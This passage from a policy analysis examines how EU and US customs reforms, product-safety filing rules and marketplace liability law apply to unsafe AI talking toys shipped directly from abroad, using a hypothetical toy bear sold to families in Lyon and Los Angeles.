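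At the present rate, random checks would hardly deter the seller. Risk profiles make detection more likely because customs can use one inspected bear to find the other 499, if the authority tests it and circulates the result. The seller can then change the brand and the account name, so the profile also needs something harder to change, such as the factory or the bear's app.

Sellers may also benefit from differences in enforcement between countries. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *By 2025, 97 per cent of parcels in the European Union*, the best-performing countries identified non-compliant products at 384 times the rate of the worst-performing ones in 2025, down from 1,884 times a year earlier. Some of this gap may come from differences in the goods that pass through each country. Even so, a seller that can choose where its parcels enter has a reason to avoid the stricter airports, because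 a device that clears customs in one EU country can be sent to a family in any other.

### What the 2025 European checks found

EU countries carried out a coordinated campaign in two phases in 2025. In the first, between April and June, customs officers and market surveillance authorities checked 20,000 toys and small electronic devices that people had bought online from outside the EU. More than half were non-compliant, according to the European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action shows most third-country e-commerce goods* (2026). Laboratories tested a selection of the products and found that 84% of those tested were dangerous.

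The second phase covered 11,338 other products, which the Bulgarian Ministry of Health breaks down into 5,772 cosmetics, 2,092 items of personal protective equipment and 3,474 food supplements. Officers found 65% of the cosmetics and 60% of the protective equipment non-compliant, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

The Commission's conclusion from the first phase, that most goods shipped directly to EU consumers break EU rules, is broader than the campaign supports. Agence Europe's *EU market is still facing an upsurge in non-compliant small packages* reports that countries concentrated on Shein, Temu, AliExpress and Amazon. That alone does not seriously distort the result, because those four companies account for more than 90% of small parcels entering the EU. The larger problem is that customs officers normally look for products they already suspect, so if they do their job well, the parcels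 they open break the rules more often than average.

For example, suppose 10% of toys sent by post are non-compliant, and officers are nine times as likely to open a parcel with a non-compliant toy as one with a compliant toy. Of every 1,000 toys, 100 are non-compliant and 900 are compliant, so officers will open equal numbers of each. They will report a failure rate of 50%, although the true rate is 10%.

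The 84% figure is even less representative of the market, because someone chose which of the 20,000 products to send to a laboratory. If officers sent the ones that looked worst, the figure mainly shows that they were good at spotting dangerous products. It also doesn't mean that 84% of the whole sample, or 16,800 products, were dangerous. A non-compliant product isn't always dangerous, since a safe toy with no EU address on its packaging also breaks the rules.

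The Commission could get a much better estimate at modest cost by having officers fully check 1,000 toys picked at random by a computer. That sample is a twentieth of the number of products in the first phase, and it would give the failure rate to within about three percentage points. Comparing countries with the same precision would require checking about 1,000 toys in each.

The campaign's results also cannot show how many talking toys give dangerous answers. European toy standards include no test of what a toy says in conversation, so the faults the laboratories found were almost certainly physical, chemical or electrical.

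### New European duties and a new importer

Governments have changed the rules for low-value parcels several times since 2025, partly to collect duties and partly to learn more about their contents. The same reform often serves both aims, but they help safety inspectors to very different degrees.

| Reform | State of the reform | Effect on revenue | Effect on safety information |
|---|---|---|---|
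| EU €3 duty | In force since 1 July 2026 | Raises money on low-value goods | None |
| EU handling fee | Due by November 2026 | Pays for customs work | Indirect, if it pays for more checks |
| Platforms as EU importers | Provisional deal in March 2026 | Makes duties easier to collect | Earlier data, and a company that must answer for the goods |
| End of the US exemption | Suspended worldwide since August 2025; repeal due in July 2027 | Raises money on low-value goods | More detailed declarations for many parcels |
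| US electronic certificates | In force since 8 July 2026 | None | Factory, laboratory, test date and the rules the product meets |

Until July 2026, parcels of goods worth up to €150 entered the EU duty-free. The European Commission now applies a fixed €3 duty to each type of item in such a parcel. According to EY, the duty is charged per tariff subheading, so it comes to €3 in total for two identical toy bears and €6 for a bear and a shirt.

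The duty applies to parcels from sellers that use the Import One-Stop Shop, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Under this EU system, the seller or marketplace collects value added tax when the customer pays. The carrier or agent that declares the parcel normally pays the duty at the border and recovers it from the seller or marketplace. The family in Lyon will probably end up paying the duty as part of the price.

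At 2025 volumes, with one item in each parcel, the duty would raise about €17.7 billion a year. The real amount will be lower if people order less. Hiring 1,100 extra inspectors at an assumed €60,000 each would cost €66 million, less than 0.4% of the €17.7 billion. But no rule reserves the money for product checks. EU countries keep a quarter of customs duties to cover the cost of collection and pass the rest to the EU budget.

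The €3 duty is the same for a bear with no guardrails as for a carefully tested one, so it does little for safety directly. It might help indirectly if sellers start sending bears in bulk to a European warehouse, where an inspector can find the stock and a local company. The handling fee may also encourage this. Cyprus Mail's *Finance minister hails landmark deal to modernise European borders* (2026) reports that from 2028 the fee should be lower for importers that operate a customs warehouse, because checks are easier there. The handling fee is meant to cover the costs of customs and is separate from a proposed market surveillance fee.

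The broader customs reform would do more for safety. Customs rules currently make the carrier and the person who ordered a parcel responsible for it, though neither knows much about the product. Under the deal that Parliament and the EU governments reached in March 2026, online platforms that sell into the EU would become the importers. Matheson's *Political agreement reached on EU customs reform package* describes them as responsible for duties and regulatory compliance. Companies that repeatedly break the rules could face fines of 1% to 6% of their annual EU sales, according to Retail Systems' *EU agrees sweeping customs overhaul targeting ecommerce imports*.

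The European Parliament's *Deal reached on Union Customs Code reform* called the agreement provisional because Parliament and the Council still had to approve it formally. The agreement would also create an EU customs authority and a central data hub showing the flow of goods in real time. Baker McKenzie expects the hub to be operational in July 2028, when normal duties would replace the €3 charge.

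If Spain refused the Lyon bear on Monday, a shared hub could flag the same product in Belgium on Tuesday, which 27 separate systems cannot do. The hub could do this only if the data identified the product precisely, because a description such as "plush toy, €40" would match far too many parcels.

### The end of the American exemption

The United States used to let in goods worth up to $800, such as a $45 toy bear from Shenzhen, duty-free under its de minimis exemption. GAO explains that importers could also leave out tariff codes and other entry details, so the targeting software had very little data to work with.

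President Trump used an emergency powers act to suspend the de minimis exemption for goods from China and Hong Kong in May 2025 and from all countries on 29 August 2025. The Supreme Court ruled on 20 February 2026 that the act does not authorise tariffs, but Troutman (2026) notes that the ruling left the suspension in place. The president signed the White House's order *Continuing the Suspension of Duty-Free De Minimis Treatment for All Countries* (2026) the same day, which continued the suspension on a separate legal basis and included postal parcels.

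The US trade court has since upheld the suspension, according to TaxProf Blog's *CIT Upholds Trump's Suspension of the De Minimis Tariff Exemption* (2026). The outcome of any appeal will matter for only a few months, because Congress has repealed the exemption, effective 1 July 2027.

The change brought better information as well as revenue, at least for courier parcels, which now need a regular customs entry. GAO found the situation less clear for postal parcels. In October 2026, CBP proposed filling that gap with a new electronic entry for mail, an extra piece of data from carriers and bonds for some low-value entries. NoticeWatch's *Low-Value Shipments* (2026) gives 7 December 2026 as the deadline for comments, so the rule is some way from taking effect.

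### Filing certificates electronically

The CPSC's electronic filing rule is the only one of these reforms that concerns safety alone. Investigators used to see a certificate only after choosing a shipment to examine, so they couldn't use certificates to choose shipments. Since 8 July 2026, importers have had to send the certificate data to CBP when they file the customs entry. The CPSC's risk-scoring software can then use it while the goods are still at the port.

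Foley's *CPSC eFiling Begins July 2026* lists seven items for importers to file: a product identifier, the safety rules the product meets, the date of manufacture, the place of manufacture, the date of the latest test, the laboratory, and the person who keeps the records. An importer can send these with every shipment, or store them once in a CPSC registry and cite that entry for later shipments. The CPSC is focusing first on about 600 tariff codes, including some for toys.

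Some evidence suggests that this information will help. In a 2018 study that GAO cites, shipments without a certificate were five times as likely to break rules such as those on lead and phthalates. Feldman told the toy industry that the CPSC was withdrawing its acceptance of Chinese laboratories that issue false reports. The agency could now search by laboratory name for every shipment that relies on one of these laboratories.

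The rule covers low-value goods, but it is hard to apply to a parcel sent to a family. Covington's *CPSC Revises Requirements for Certificates of Compliance* (2025) notes that postal and de minimis shipments have no importer of record. Under CPSC's *Certificates of Compliance* (2025), the owner, purchaser, recipient or customs broker could count as the importer instead. The family in Los Angeles normally would not count, which leaves the seller or a broker. Keller and Heckman's *CPSC Approves eFiling Rule* says it is unclear how the agency will enforce the rule for such parcels.

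Unsafe devices are even harder to stop when they arrive by mail. The seller of a mailed bear must enter the certificate in the CPSC registry before the bear arrives, but does not send it with a customs entry. The registry and the customs filing system are separate (Nordqvist, 2026, *US product safety e-filing rules reach foreign-trade zone shipments in January*). An investigator holding the parcel may therefore have to search for the certificate, and if the seller never filed one, no customs entry will show that it is missing.

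GAO mainly criticized the CPSC for having no plan to check whether importers file on time and truthfully, or to respond when they don't. The CPSC agreed to write one, but GAO lists its recommendation to do so as open.

In the announcement by CPSC (2026), Feldman said that electronic filing "creates no new testing, certification, or compliance obligations". A toy bear that gives dangerous answers can have an accurate certificate, because the toy standard doesn't cover speech. Good paperwork might even lower the bear's risk score and make an examination less likely.

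### Which data fields would help

None of the seven items that American importers file describes software. For AI toys, the most useful addition would be a yes-or-no field stating whether the product uses generative AI to hold conversations. No tariff code distinguishes these toys from others, so customs currently has no reliable way to identify them. The field would also let authorities count how many enter the country.

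An authorisation number, such as the FCC ID of the Los Angeles bear's radio equipment, would be the easiest of the more detailed fields to check. Software could look up the number and flag it if it didn't exist or belonged to a different kind of device. The FCC once collected these numbers from importers on a form it abolished in 2017. A mismatch would be a good reason to open the parcel, though a match would prove little because a seller can copy a valid number.

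The EU has no equivalent number for most radio equipment, since makers usually certify their own products. The digital product passport could provide one for toys from 2030, because under the new toy regulation customs officers are meant to check the passport's number against a central register.

Naming the model provider on the customs declaration would help an authority that already knew of a problem. After OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access, for example, a declaration that named OpenAI as the provider of the Kumma bear's model would have been a reason to ask questions. The provider could check the declared toymaker against its customer accounts, unless the model was open-weight. Customs would have to require the provider's name for all models, because singling out Chinese ones would invite the same trade complaint as an outright ban.

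The software version is of limited use at the border, because the software on the bear's chip may control only the microphone and the Wi-Fi connection, and the maker can replace the model on the server an hour after the parcel clears customs. It would be better to ask which model and server settings the laboratory tested, and when. An inspector who later bought the same bear could then check whether the maker had changed them since the test.

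Sellers can lie in any of these fields, and a customs officer inspecting a parcel cannot check most of the answers. But a false declaration is itself a violation, and an authority can prove it with documents instead of testing the device in hundreds of conversations. Governments could limit the paperwork by requiring the extra fields only for toys and other devices whose sellers answer yes to the question about AI.

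## Deciding when a marketplace is legally responsible

A marketplace has information about the Lyon bear that no customs declaration contains, such as the seller's payment details, the number of bears sold and the buyers' complaints. It can also stop sales of the bear within minutes. When the seller is a trader in Shenzhen who doesn't answer letters, the marketplace is the obvious company to pursue.

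Under European and American law, a marketplace that buys devices and resells them is a retailer, with a retailer's duties. If it only hosts another seller's offer, courts usually don't treat it as the seller, just as they wouldn't treat a newspaper as the seller of the cars in its classified ads. But large marketplaces also rank the offers, take the payment and often store and deliver the goods.

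Suppose a four-year-old in Lyon asks the bear about matches, follows its instructions and burns a hand, and the same happens to a child in Los Angeles. The two families would have quite different claims against the marketplace, and neither would be easy to win.

### The European hosting exemption

Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, a company that stores information for its users is not liable for illegal content it does not know about. Illegal content includes an offer to sell an illegal product. Once the company learns of the content, it must act quickly to remove it. The Act also forbids EU countries from making marketplaces monitor everything they host.

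A marketplace can lose this protection in several ways. The simplest is to fail to act on a notice. The notice must be precise enough for a careful company to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice that the bear's listing names no responsible person in the EU would easily meet this standard. A transcript of the bear talking about matches might not, because the EU has no agreed test for what a toy may say, and the marketplace could reply that it could not tell whether the answer was illegal.

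A marketplace can also lose the exemption by taking an active part in the sale. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that promoting particular offers or helping sellers present them better may count as taking an active part. Storing the offers, setting the terms of service and charging a fee are not enough. Under the Act, a marketplace also doesn't lose the exemption merely because it looks for illegal listings in good faith.

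Finally, a marketplace loses its exemption from consumer protection claims under Article 6(3) if an average consumer would believe that the marketplace, or someone under its control, was supplying the product. The Act's recitals give the example of a marketplace that hides the trader's name until after the purchase. The Court of Justice had already applied similar reasoning to an offline sale in *Wathelet* (2016), where it held that a garage selling a car for a private owner could count as the seller if it had not made the owner's role clear to the buyer.

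Losing the exemption only removes a defence, so the family still needs a law under which the marketplace owes compensation. Ashton's *European product act*, a paper for members of the European Parliament, points out that the Digital Services Act does not make marketplaces liable for the products on sale. The marketplace is probably not liable if the Lyon child is the first to be hurt and nobody had complained about the bear. But if it had received a clear report of an earlier burn and left the listing up for two months, a French court could treat that as negligence.

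### Checking the trader

Article 30 of the Digital Services Act requires a marketplace to identify traders before they can sell. The marketplace must collect each trader's contact details, a copy of an identity document, payment account details, any trade register number and a promise to sell only lawful products. It must make its best efforts to check that the information is reliable, for example against free official databases, and must show buyers the trader's name and contact details. Marketplaces run by small companies are generally exempt.

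Under Article 31 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a marketplace must design its pages so that traders can supply the information EU law requires, and try to check that they have done so before the offer appears. Afterwards, it must make reasonable efforts to check products at random against official databases of illegal goods. These random checks would find an unsafe device only if an authority had already reported it.

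These duties would give the Lyon family a name and address in Shenzhen, which helps if the family wants to sue the seller. A marketplace that neglects these duties risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but none of the fine goes to the family.

Catalina Goanta, a law professor quoted in *Black Friday Comes With a Price as EU Tightens Scrutiny* (Soares, 2026), calls Article 30 "a very high compliance burden" for a marketplace with as many traders as Temu, which reported over 100,000 independent sellers in the United Kingdom alone. She also mentions young people in the Netherlands who set up businesses forwarding orders to foreign suppliers while knowing little about their own legal duties. An identity check would confirm who these traders are, but they might know nothing about the toy they sell.

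### Two working days to obey an order

Article 22 of the General Product Safety Regulation gives authorities a more direct power over listings. This power extends to toys because the regulation's chapter on marketplaces also covers products that have their own safety law. If the French authority finds the bear dangerous, it can order the marketplace to remove the listing, block access to it or display a warning. The marketplace must comply within two working days, so the bear may stay on sale until Tuesday if the order arrives on a Friday.

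The order can also cover identical listings for a set period, provided the marketplace can find them with automated tools and does not have to judge each one itself. These tools may miss a listing if the seller changes the bear's name and photograph.

Anyone else, including the child's parents, can send the marketplace a safety notice. The marketplace must process the notice within three working days but does not have to agree with it. An authority with a good recording of the bear's answer should therefore issue an order, so that the marketplace does not have to decide whether the answer was illegal.

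Marketplaces have met the administrative duties in Article 22 more fully than the duties about listings. *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in a 2026 check of 35 marketplaces, 91% had registered with the EU's Safety Gate portal for dangerous products and named a contact for authorities, up from 53% a year earlier. But 42% of the nearly 1,700 listings checked lacked required information. The check covered childcare and gym products, so the rate for AI toys could differ.

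Removing the listing under Article 22 protects only future buyers, so it would do little for the child who has already been burned. But if the child was burned after the marketplace had ignored an order, the missed deadline would be useful evidence of fault in a French court.

### Who pays under the new Product Liability Directive

People in the EU have been able to claim compensation for defective products since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. They must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A toy bear sold before that date stays under the old rules, even if it hurts a child later.

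EUbusiness reported that EU countries had two years to write the directive into national law, and some usually miss such deadlines. A delay would matter to the family because a directive does not by itself create duties for a private company. If France were late, French courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they could not apply the directive directly against the marketplace.

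The directive covers software, including AI systems, and keeps manufacturers responsible for defects that arise after the sale from updates they control. This matters for the bear because its model can change overnight. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if the bear failed to meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the family has shown that one is likely.

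The maker's best reply would be that the bear only gave information. Under the directive's recitals, information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction, but the Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

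As in the United States, the family should therefore complain about the missing filter rather than the sentence about matches. No court has yet ruled on this argument in a case involving an AI toy.

Even if the bear is defective, the marketplace is one of the last companies that might have to pay. The manufacturer and any EU importer, representative or fulfilment provider come first. If the family can't identify any such business in the EU, it can ask the marketplace to name one. If the marketplace fails to do so within a month, it can be liable, but only if an average buyer would have thought it was supplying the bear (the condition in Article 6(3)).

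A marketplace can avoid that condition by clearly displaying the trader's name. If the Lyon listing shows "Sold and shipped by" followed by the name of a Shenzhen company, the family probably has no claim against the marketplace, however unsafe the bear was. EU countries may set up a fund for people who can find nobody to sue, but the directive does not require it.

If the marketplace instead stores the bear in France and posts it to the family, it is also a fulfilment service provider. It is then liable if the bear has no EU importer or representative, whatever the buyer believed about the seller. This gives marketplaces a reason to prefer direct shipping for toys they know little about.

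### Is Amazon a distributor?

Under American product safety law, a marketplace's responsibility also depends on what it does with the goods. In July 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) decided that Amazon was a "distributor" of more than 400,000 items that it had stored and shipped for other sellers through its Fulfilled by Amazon service. The items included carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound, hairdryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules.

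Amazon argued that it was only a third-party logistics provider, which the law exempts. The exemption covers companies that "solely" receive, hold or transport a product without owning it. The commission found that Amazon did too much to qualify, because it also takes payment, handles returns and answers customers' questions. The word "solely" makes this a fairly natural reading of the statute. Amazon replied that its website and its warehouses are separate services, and that the warehouse service on its own looks much like an ordinary logistics company.

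Amazon had already contacted buyers and given them Amazon credit. The commission considered this inadequate and in January 2025 ordered the company to send clearer warnings and to refund buyers who proved they had disposed of the product. In March 2025 Amazon challenged the order in a federal court in Maryland. It repeated its argument about logistics providers and added that the commission's structure was unconstitutional, partly because the same agency acts as prosecutor and judge.

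If the courts uphold the commission's reading, a marketplace that keeps the Los Angeles bear in its own warehouse will have to report substantial hazards and may have to carry out a recall. If Amazon wins on the definition, the CPSC will have to pursue the seller. If Amazon wins only on the constitutional point, the definition will remain unsettled.

Neither result would help much with the bear in this example. The seller ships it from Shenzhen and the marketplace never receives it, so under the CPSC's reasoning the marketplace would not be its distributor. The CPSC's current chairman also denies that the agency can act on what a toy says. Even a successful recall would only refund the $45, without compensating the child for the burned hand.

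### American courts disagree about who sold the product

The Los Angeles family would bring a claim for the injury under state law. Most states hold every commercial seller of a defective product, including the shop and the maker, strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. Courts have disagreed about whether Amazon counts as a seller of other traders' goods.

| Case | Injury | Who shipped the product | Result for Amazon |
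|---|---|---|---|
| *Oberdorf* (2019, Pennsylvania law) | A dog's leash sprang back and blinded the buyer in one eye | The trader | Seller, but the full court set the ruling aside and the parties settled |
| *Bolger* (2020, California) | A replacement laptop battery caused severe burns | Amazon | Can be strictly liable |
| *Loomis* (2021, California) | A hoverboard caught fire | The trader | Can be strictly liable |
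| *McMillan* (2021, Texas) | A toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control | Amazon | Not a seller |

In *Bolger*, the California court considered that Amazon had attracted the buyer, taken the payment, stored the battery and shipped it in Amazon packaging. The court added that Amazon could press its sellers to improve safety and might be the only company an injured buyer could reach. *Loomis* extended this reasoning to a product that Amazon had never stored, because Amazon still controlled much of the transaction.

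The Texas Supreme Court gave most weight to ownership. It held in *McMillan* that Amazon was not a seller under the state's statutory definition if another trader kept legal title to the product until the sale, even though Amazon had stored and delivered it. The Texas and California approaches differ partly because California's judges developed strict liability themselves and could adapt it to online trade, while the Texas court had to interpret a definition written by legislators.

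The American counterpart to the European hosting exemption is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of other people's information. Unlike the European exemption, it generally still protects a marketplace that leaves a listing up after a complaint. But it covers publishing, not selling. The California court in *Bolger* allowed the claim because it concerned Amazon's part in the sale rather than the wording of the listing.

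The burned child in Los Angeles could therefore have a claim against the marketplace under *Loomis*, even though the bear came directly from Shenzhen. The family would still have to prove that the missing guardrail was a design defect and caused the burn. If the same child lived in Houston, the claim would probably fail before the court considered the bear's answers.

### American checks on sellers

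The federal INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, is the nearest American equivalent to Article 30. It requires marketplaces to collect and verify the bank details, tax number and contact information of "high-volume" sellers, those with at least 200 sales of new goods and $5,000 in revenue over twelve months. Sellers who earn $20,000 a year on a marketplace must normally also disclose their name and address to buyers.

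A trader who sells 200 bears at $45 takes in $9,000, so the marketplace has to verify the account. Buyers would not be entitled to the trader's address until sales reached 445 bears. A trader could stay below both limits by splitting sales across several marketplaces, because each counts only the sales on its own site.

Congress passed the act mainly to stop people selling stolen and counterfeit goods, so it doesn't require anyone to check the product or its safety certificate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce it, and an injured family cannot sue under it. It could help the Los Angeles family because an investigator could demand the verified records and find out who received the money for the bear.

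### What the leaked European Product Act would change

The European Commission has been preparing a broader response to direct sales from abroad. Its planned European Product Act would revise the EU's market surveillance regulation and the common framework behind the CE mark. A draft leaked in September 2026 included liability for marketplaces, a market surveillance fee and centralised enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes major import overhaul* (2026).

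According to *Online shopping shake-up* (Tanti, 2026), which gives more detail of the Euronews report, every imported product would need a business in the EU that is legally responsible if the product breaks the rules. That would change little for the bear, because EU law already requires such a business for 20 of the 71 product categories with common EU rules, and toys are among the 20, according to *Towards the European Product Act* (2026), a paper by the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC).

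The new duties for marketplaces would matter more. Marketplaces would have to verify that a product carries a digital product passport or another record that identifies the manufacturer. In *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels*, Kroet (2026), who also saw the draft, describes marketplaces as becoming responsible for checking products. Going by Tanti's account, that mostly means checking records, which is much easier than testing toys. Toys will not need a passport until August 2030, and the manufacturer fills it in. A marketplace could confirm that the passport exists without learning anything about the bear's guardrails.

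EuroCommerce (2026), which represents European retailers, supports using the passport to counter non-compliant direct shipments and to help identify the responsible business in the EU. The passport should help identify that business fairly well if someone also confirms that the business it names has agreed to the role.

Under the draft, a marketplace that learns of a non-compliant product would have to remove it and keep it from reappearing. Today an authority can order the removal of identical listings for a limited period. The draft seems to go further, because a notice would trigger the duty and the duty would cover future listings. A marketplace could practically comply by matching photographs or passport numbers. But if the duty also covered the same bear under a new name, the marketplace would have to examine every talking toy, which would be hard to reconcile with the ban on general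 monitoring.

A marketplace that failed in these duties could, in some circumstances, become legally responsible for the product. For the Lyon child's family, much would depend on the law's final wording. If it treated the marketplace as having placed the bear on the EU market, the family might be able to claim compensation from the marketplace as an importer under the Product Liability Directive. If it only let authorities order corrections and impose fines, the family would be no better off.

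Importers would also pay the surveillance fee, which would be based on the estimated cost of checks and would be lower for goods that arrive in bulk. World trade law limits import fees to the approximate cost of the service provided, so basing the fee on the cost of checks should make it easier to defend. Unlike the €3 customs duty, the fee would help pay for product checks.

The Commission was due to present the act on 6 October 2026, but on 25 November Soares reported that it was still delayed. Once the Commission proposes the text, Parliament and the EU governments will have to agree on it, so none of these duties will apply to a bear bought this Christmas.

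### Should marketplaces have the same liability as sellers?

Consumer groups have for years wanted marketplaces to be liable for dangerous products sold by others. In July 2022, BEUC regretted that the General Product Safety Regulation would not make them liable, according to Agence Europe's *General Product Safety Regulation*. European toymakers also want this liability, and Toy Industries of Europe published the same appeal as the consumer groups in *Joint letter on EPA and platforms* (2026).

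In BEUC's *Joint letter to EVP Stéphane Séjourné on the European Product Act* (2026), 88 associations make four demands:

- Every product must have a business in the EU that is legally responsible for its compliance.
- Before listing a foreign seller's product, a platform must make sure that such a business has ensured that the product complies.
- A platform must count as placing a product on the market when it meets the condition in Article 6(3).
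- If no other responsible business exists in the EU, or nobody can trace it, the platform must take on the role.

The last demand would make the most difference, because a platform could not avoid it by displaying the seller's name. It is also the best justified, because the marketplace chose to admit the seller, earns money from the sale and can hold back payments or demand insurance, while the Lyon family can do none of this. The customs reform may make platforms importers, but Ashton describes their responsibility for product compliance as optional, and the associations object that customs law stops applying once goods enter the EU.

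Marketplaces reply that they cannot inspect everything they list. If each of 100,000 sellers offered ten products and each product took an hour to check, the work would take about 600 people a full year, and far more people for marketplaces with hundreds of millions of listings. This is a good argument against making marketplaces test every product, but a weaker one against making them test AI toys. If each of the 1,500 or so Chinese AI toy companies offered one toy, testing every toy in 100 hours of conversation would take about 90 people a year, and the marketplace could make the sellers pay.

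They also warn that small sellers would suffer. A marketplace that might have to pay for injuries will want test reports and insurance, which small toymakers can least afford. Some honest sellers would probably leave the marketplace. A seller too small to test a talking toy for three-year-olds arguably shouldn't sell one, but the same rule would affect people who sell wooden blocks.

The third concern is that marketplaces would remove safe products along with dangerous ones. Suppose a marketplace earns $6.75 in commission on a $45 bear, and each injury claim costs it $100,000. A careful maker's bear leads to one claim per 100,000 sold, or $1 a bear, and a careless maker's bear leads to one per 5,000, or $20 a bear. If the marketplace can't tell them apart and sells equal numbers of each, claims will cost it an average of $10.50 a bear, which is more than its commission, so it will remove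 both. With a reliable test, it would keep the careful maker's bear. Full liability would therefore work better for lead or batteries, which have tests, than for conversation, which has no agreed test.

Some of the problem may lie in enforcement rather than in gaps in the law. Ashton reports that the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, concluded this about the market surveillance regulation in April 2026. It recommended minimum quality criteria for authorised representatives and a public database of them. The Commission is already using the Digital Services Act against Temu, which it preliminarily found in breach in November.

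Even with better enforcement, the Lyon family would have nobody to sue if the bear's representative turned out not to exist. Making the marketplace liable only in that case would answer most of its objections, because it could protect itself without testing toys, by writing to the business named on the listing and getting confirmation that the business represents the maker. When European authorities tried this with 215 foreign offers in 2023, they obtained confirmation for 31.

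## How unsafe listings stay on marketplaces

A marketplace can obey an order to remove the Lyon bear and still have it on sale a week later. The order applies to a listing, and the seller, who still has the bears, can create another within an hour.

### The same product under a new name

Dangerous products often return to sale after an official warning. *Strengthening Product Safety Enforcement on Chinese E-commerce Platforms*, by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, looked at 23 public warnings that the CPSC issued over six months about products that independent traders sold on Amazon. When ITIF searched in 2025, it found none of the products on Amazon, but Temu, Shein and AliExpress listed seven of them, or copies that looked the same.

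In October 2024 the CPSC warned that a cordless drill sold under the brand name AILUKI could explode. Six months later Temu listed a nearly identical drill with the same branding from a different reseller. The CPSC had named a Shenzhen trading company as the manufacturer, but the only product that company publicly listed as its own manufacture was silver jewellery. The real factory can keep supplying new resellers until somebody finds it.

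ITIF started with products that the CPSC already considered dangerous and had found on Amazon, so Amazon could be expected to have removed them. ITIF also compared listings rather than the goods themselves, and a drill that looks the same may contain a different battery. For both reasons, seven out of 23 should not be read as a failure rate for Chinese marketplaces.

AI toys can return to sale just as easily. Mortimer (2026) reports in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that the plush bunny that gave sexual replies to a child's innocent questions was a Luocute toy. The seller advertised conversation in 66 languages and an option to clone a parent's voice. Amazon removed the bunny after a journalist asked about it, but Mortimer later reported that, according to campaigners, it was back on sale after about 48 hours.

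Some sellers keep selling unsafe products without changing their names. According to Spielwarenmesse, Toy Industries of Europe found that several toys that had failed its safety tests in 2024 were still on sale in 2025, sometimes from the same sellers, and failed again.

Suppose an unsafe toy always reappears on a marketplace two days after each removal, and an authority needs four weeks to find each new listing and have it removed. The toy is then on sale for 28 days out of every 30, or 93% of the time. If the authority works twice as fast, the figure only falls to 88%. If the marketplace instead keeps the toy off the site for 60 days after each removal, the figure falls to 32%, even with the slower authority.

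### One seller with several shops

A marketplace seller can run several shops, called storefronts, each with its own name. In its preliminary findings against Temu in November 2026, the European Commission complained that Temu punishes the storefront and not the seller behind it. If Temu closes one storefront, the seller can keep selling through the others, according to FinWave Japan's *欧州委員会、TemuがDSAに違反と暫定判断、違法製品の拡散防止策にも不備と指摘* (2026). Temu may also wait for many serious breaches, such as selling products that have failed safety checks, before it suspends a storefront.

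These two weaknesses make each other worse. If a marketplace allowed each storefront three serious breaches, a seller with five storefronts could commit 15 before losing the last one. A seller who opened a new storefront after each closure could keep committing breaches indefinitely.

Two European rules already apply to the person or company behind a storefront. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable period. The General Product Safety Regulation has a similar rule for traders who frequently offer non-compliant products. Marketplaces should know who these traders are because Article 30 of the Digital Services Act requires them to collect identity documents and payment details.

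A determined seller can still borrow a relative's identity or register another company. Either takes more time and money than opening another storefront and may leave traces, such as a shared bank account or return address.

### Listings with missing details

Under EU law, an online listing must show who made the product and, if the maker is outside the EU, who is responsible for the product inside the EU. It must also include a picture, information that identifies the product, and any safety warnings.

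In the European Commission's 2026 check of 35 marketplaces, 58% of the nearly 1,700 listings met these requirements, so about 700 did not. A marketplace could find many of the noncompliant listings without inspecting the product by using software to check for blank fields, though false addresses are harder to detect this way.

The sample gives a useful overall figure for the childcare and gym products it covered, but an average of about 49 listings per marketplace is too few to rank the marketplaces. Even with random sampling, a marketplace's true rate could be about 14 percentage points higher or lower than the measured one.

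### Ages 3 and up, or 16 to 18

On 23 November 2026 more than 155 organisations and experts wrote to the heads of Amazon and eBay asking them to stop selling AI toys. *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* (Verghese, 2026) reports that the signatories had found more than 50 AI toys on sale on Amazon's American site, mostly from little-known traders, and nearly 30 on its British site in late October. Many listings had "for kids 3+" in the title, while the age settings on the same page were 16 to 18.

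One seller listed a plush bunny for ages 3 and up, but the toy connected to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose terms require users to be at least 13.

The coalition's figures come from campaigners who want these toys off the market, and "many" is imprecise. But anyone can check the contradiction by reading the page, so the finding depends much less on the campaigners' judgement than a rating of a toy's answers would. Ordinary toys have the same problem. ITIF describes a musical toy set on Shein, marketed for children up to 3, that had contradictory age warnings and failed tests for choking, strangulation and impact hazards.

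The age matters because most of the rules that could apply to the bear protect children only up to a certain age.

| Rule | Toys or services for children | What decides the age |
|---|---|---|
| EU toy law | Under 14 | What a parent could reasonably assume from the toy |
| US certificate for children's products | 12 or younger | The maker's statement, packaging, advertising and how people commonly see the product |
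| US children's privacy law (COPPA) | Under 13 | Subject, characters, advertising and similar evidence |
| New York's ban | 12 or younger | Whom the toy is intended for |
| California's ban | Under 16 | Design, marketing or manufacture |

Sixteen is the lowest age that satisfies every limit in the table. Some sellers may have chosen it for that reason, while others may have copied it from an app's terms of use or filled in the form carelessly. The listings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation applies.

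The setting would rarely protect a seller in court, because most of these rules take account of how the seller presents the toy, and "for kids 3+" in the title clearly markets it to children as young as three. The contradiction between the setting and the title might help the authority, because it suggests that the seller knew about the age limits.

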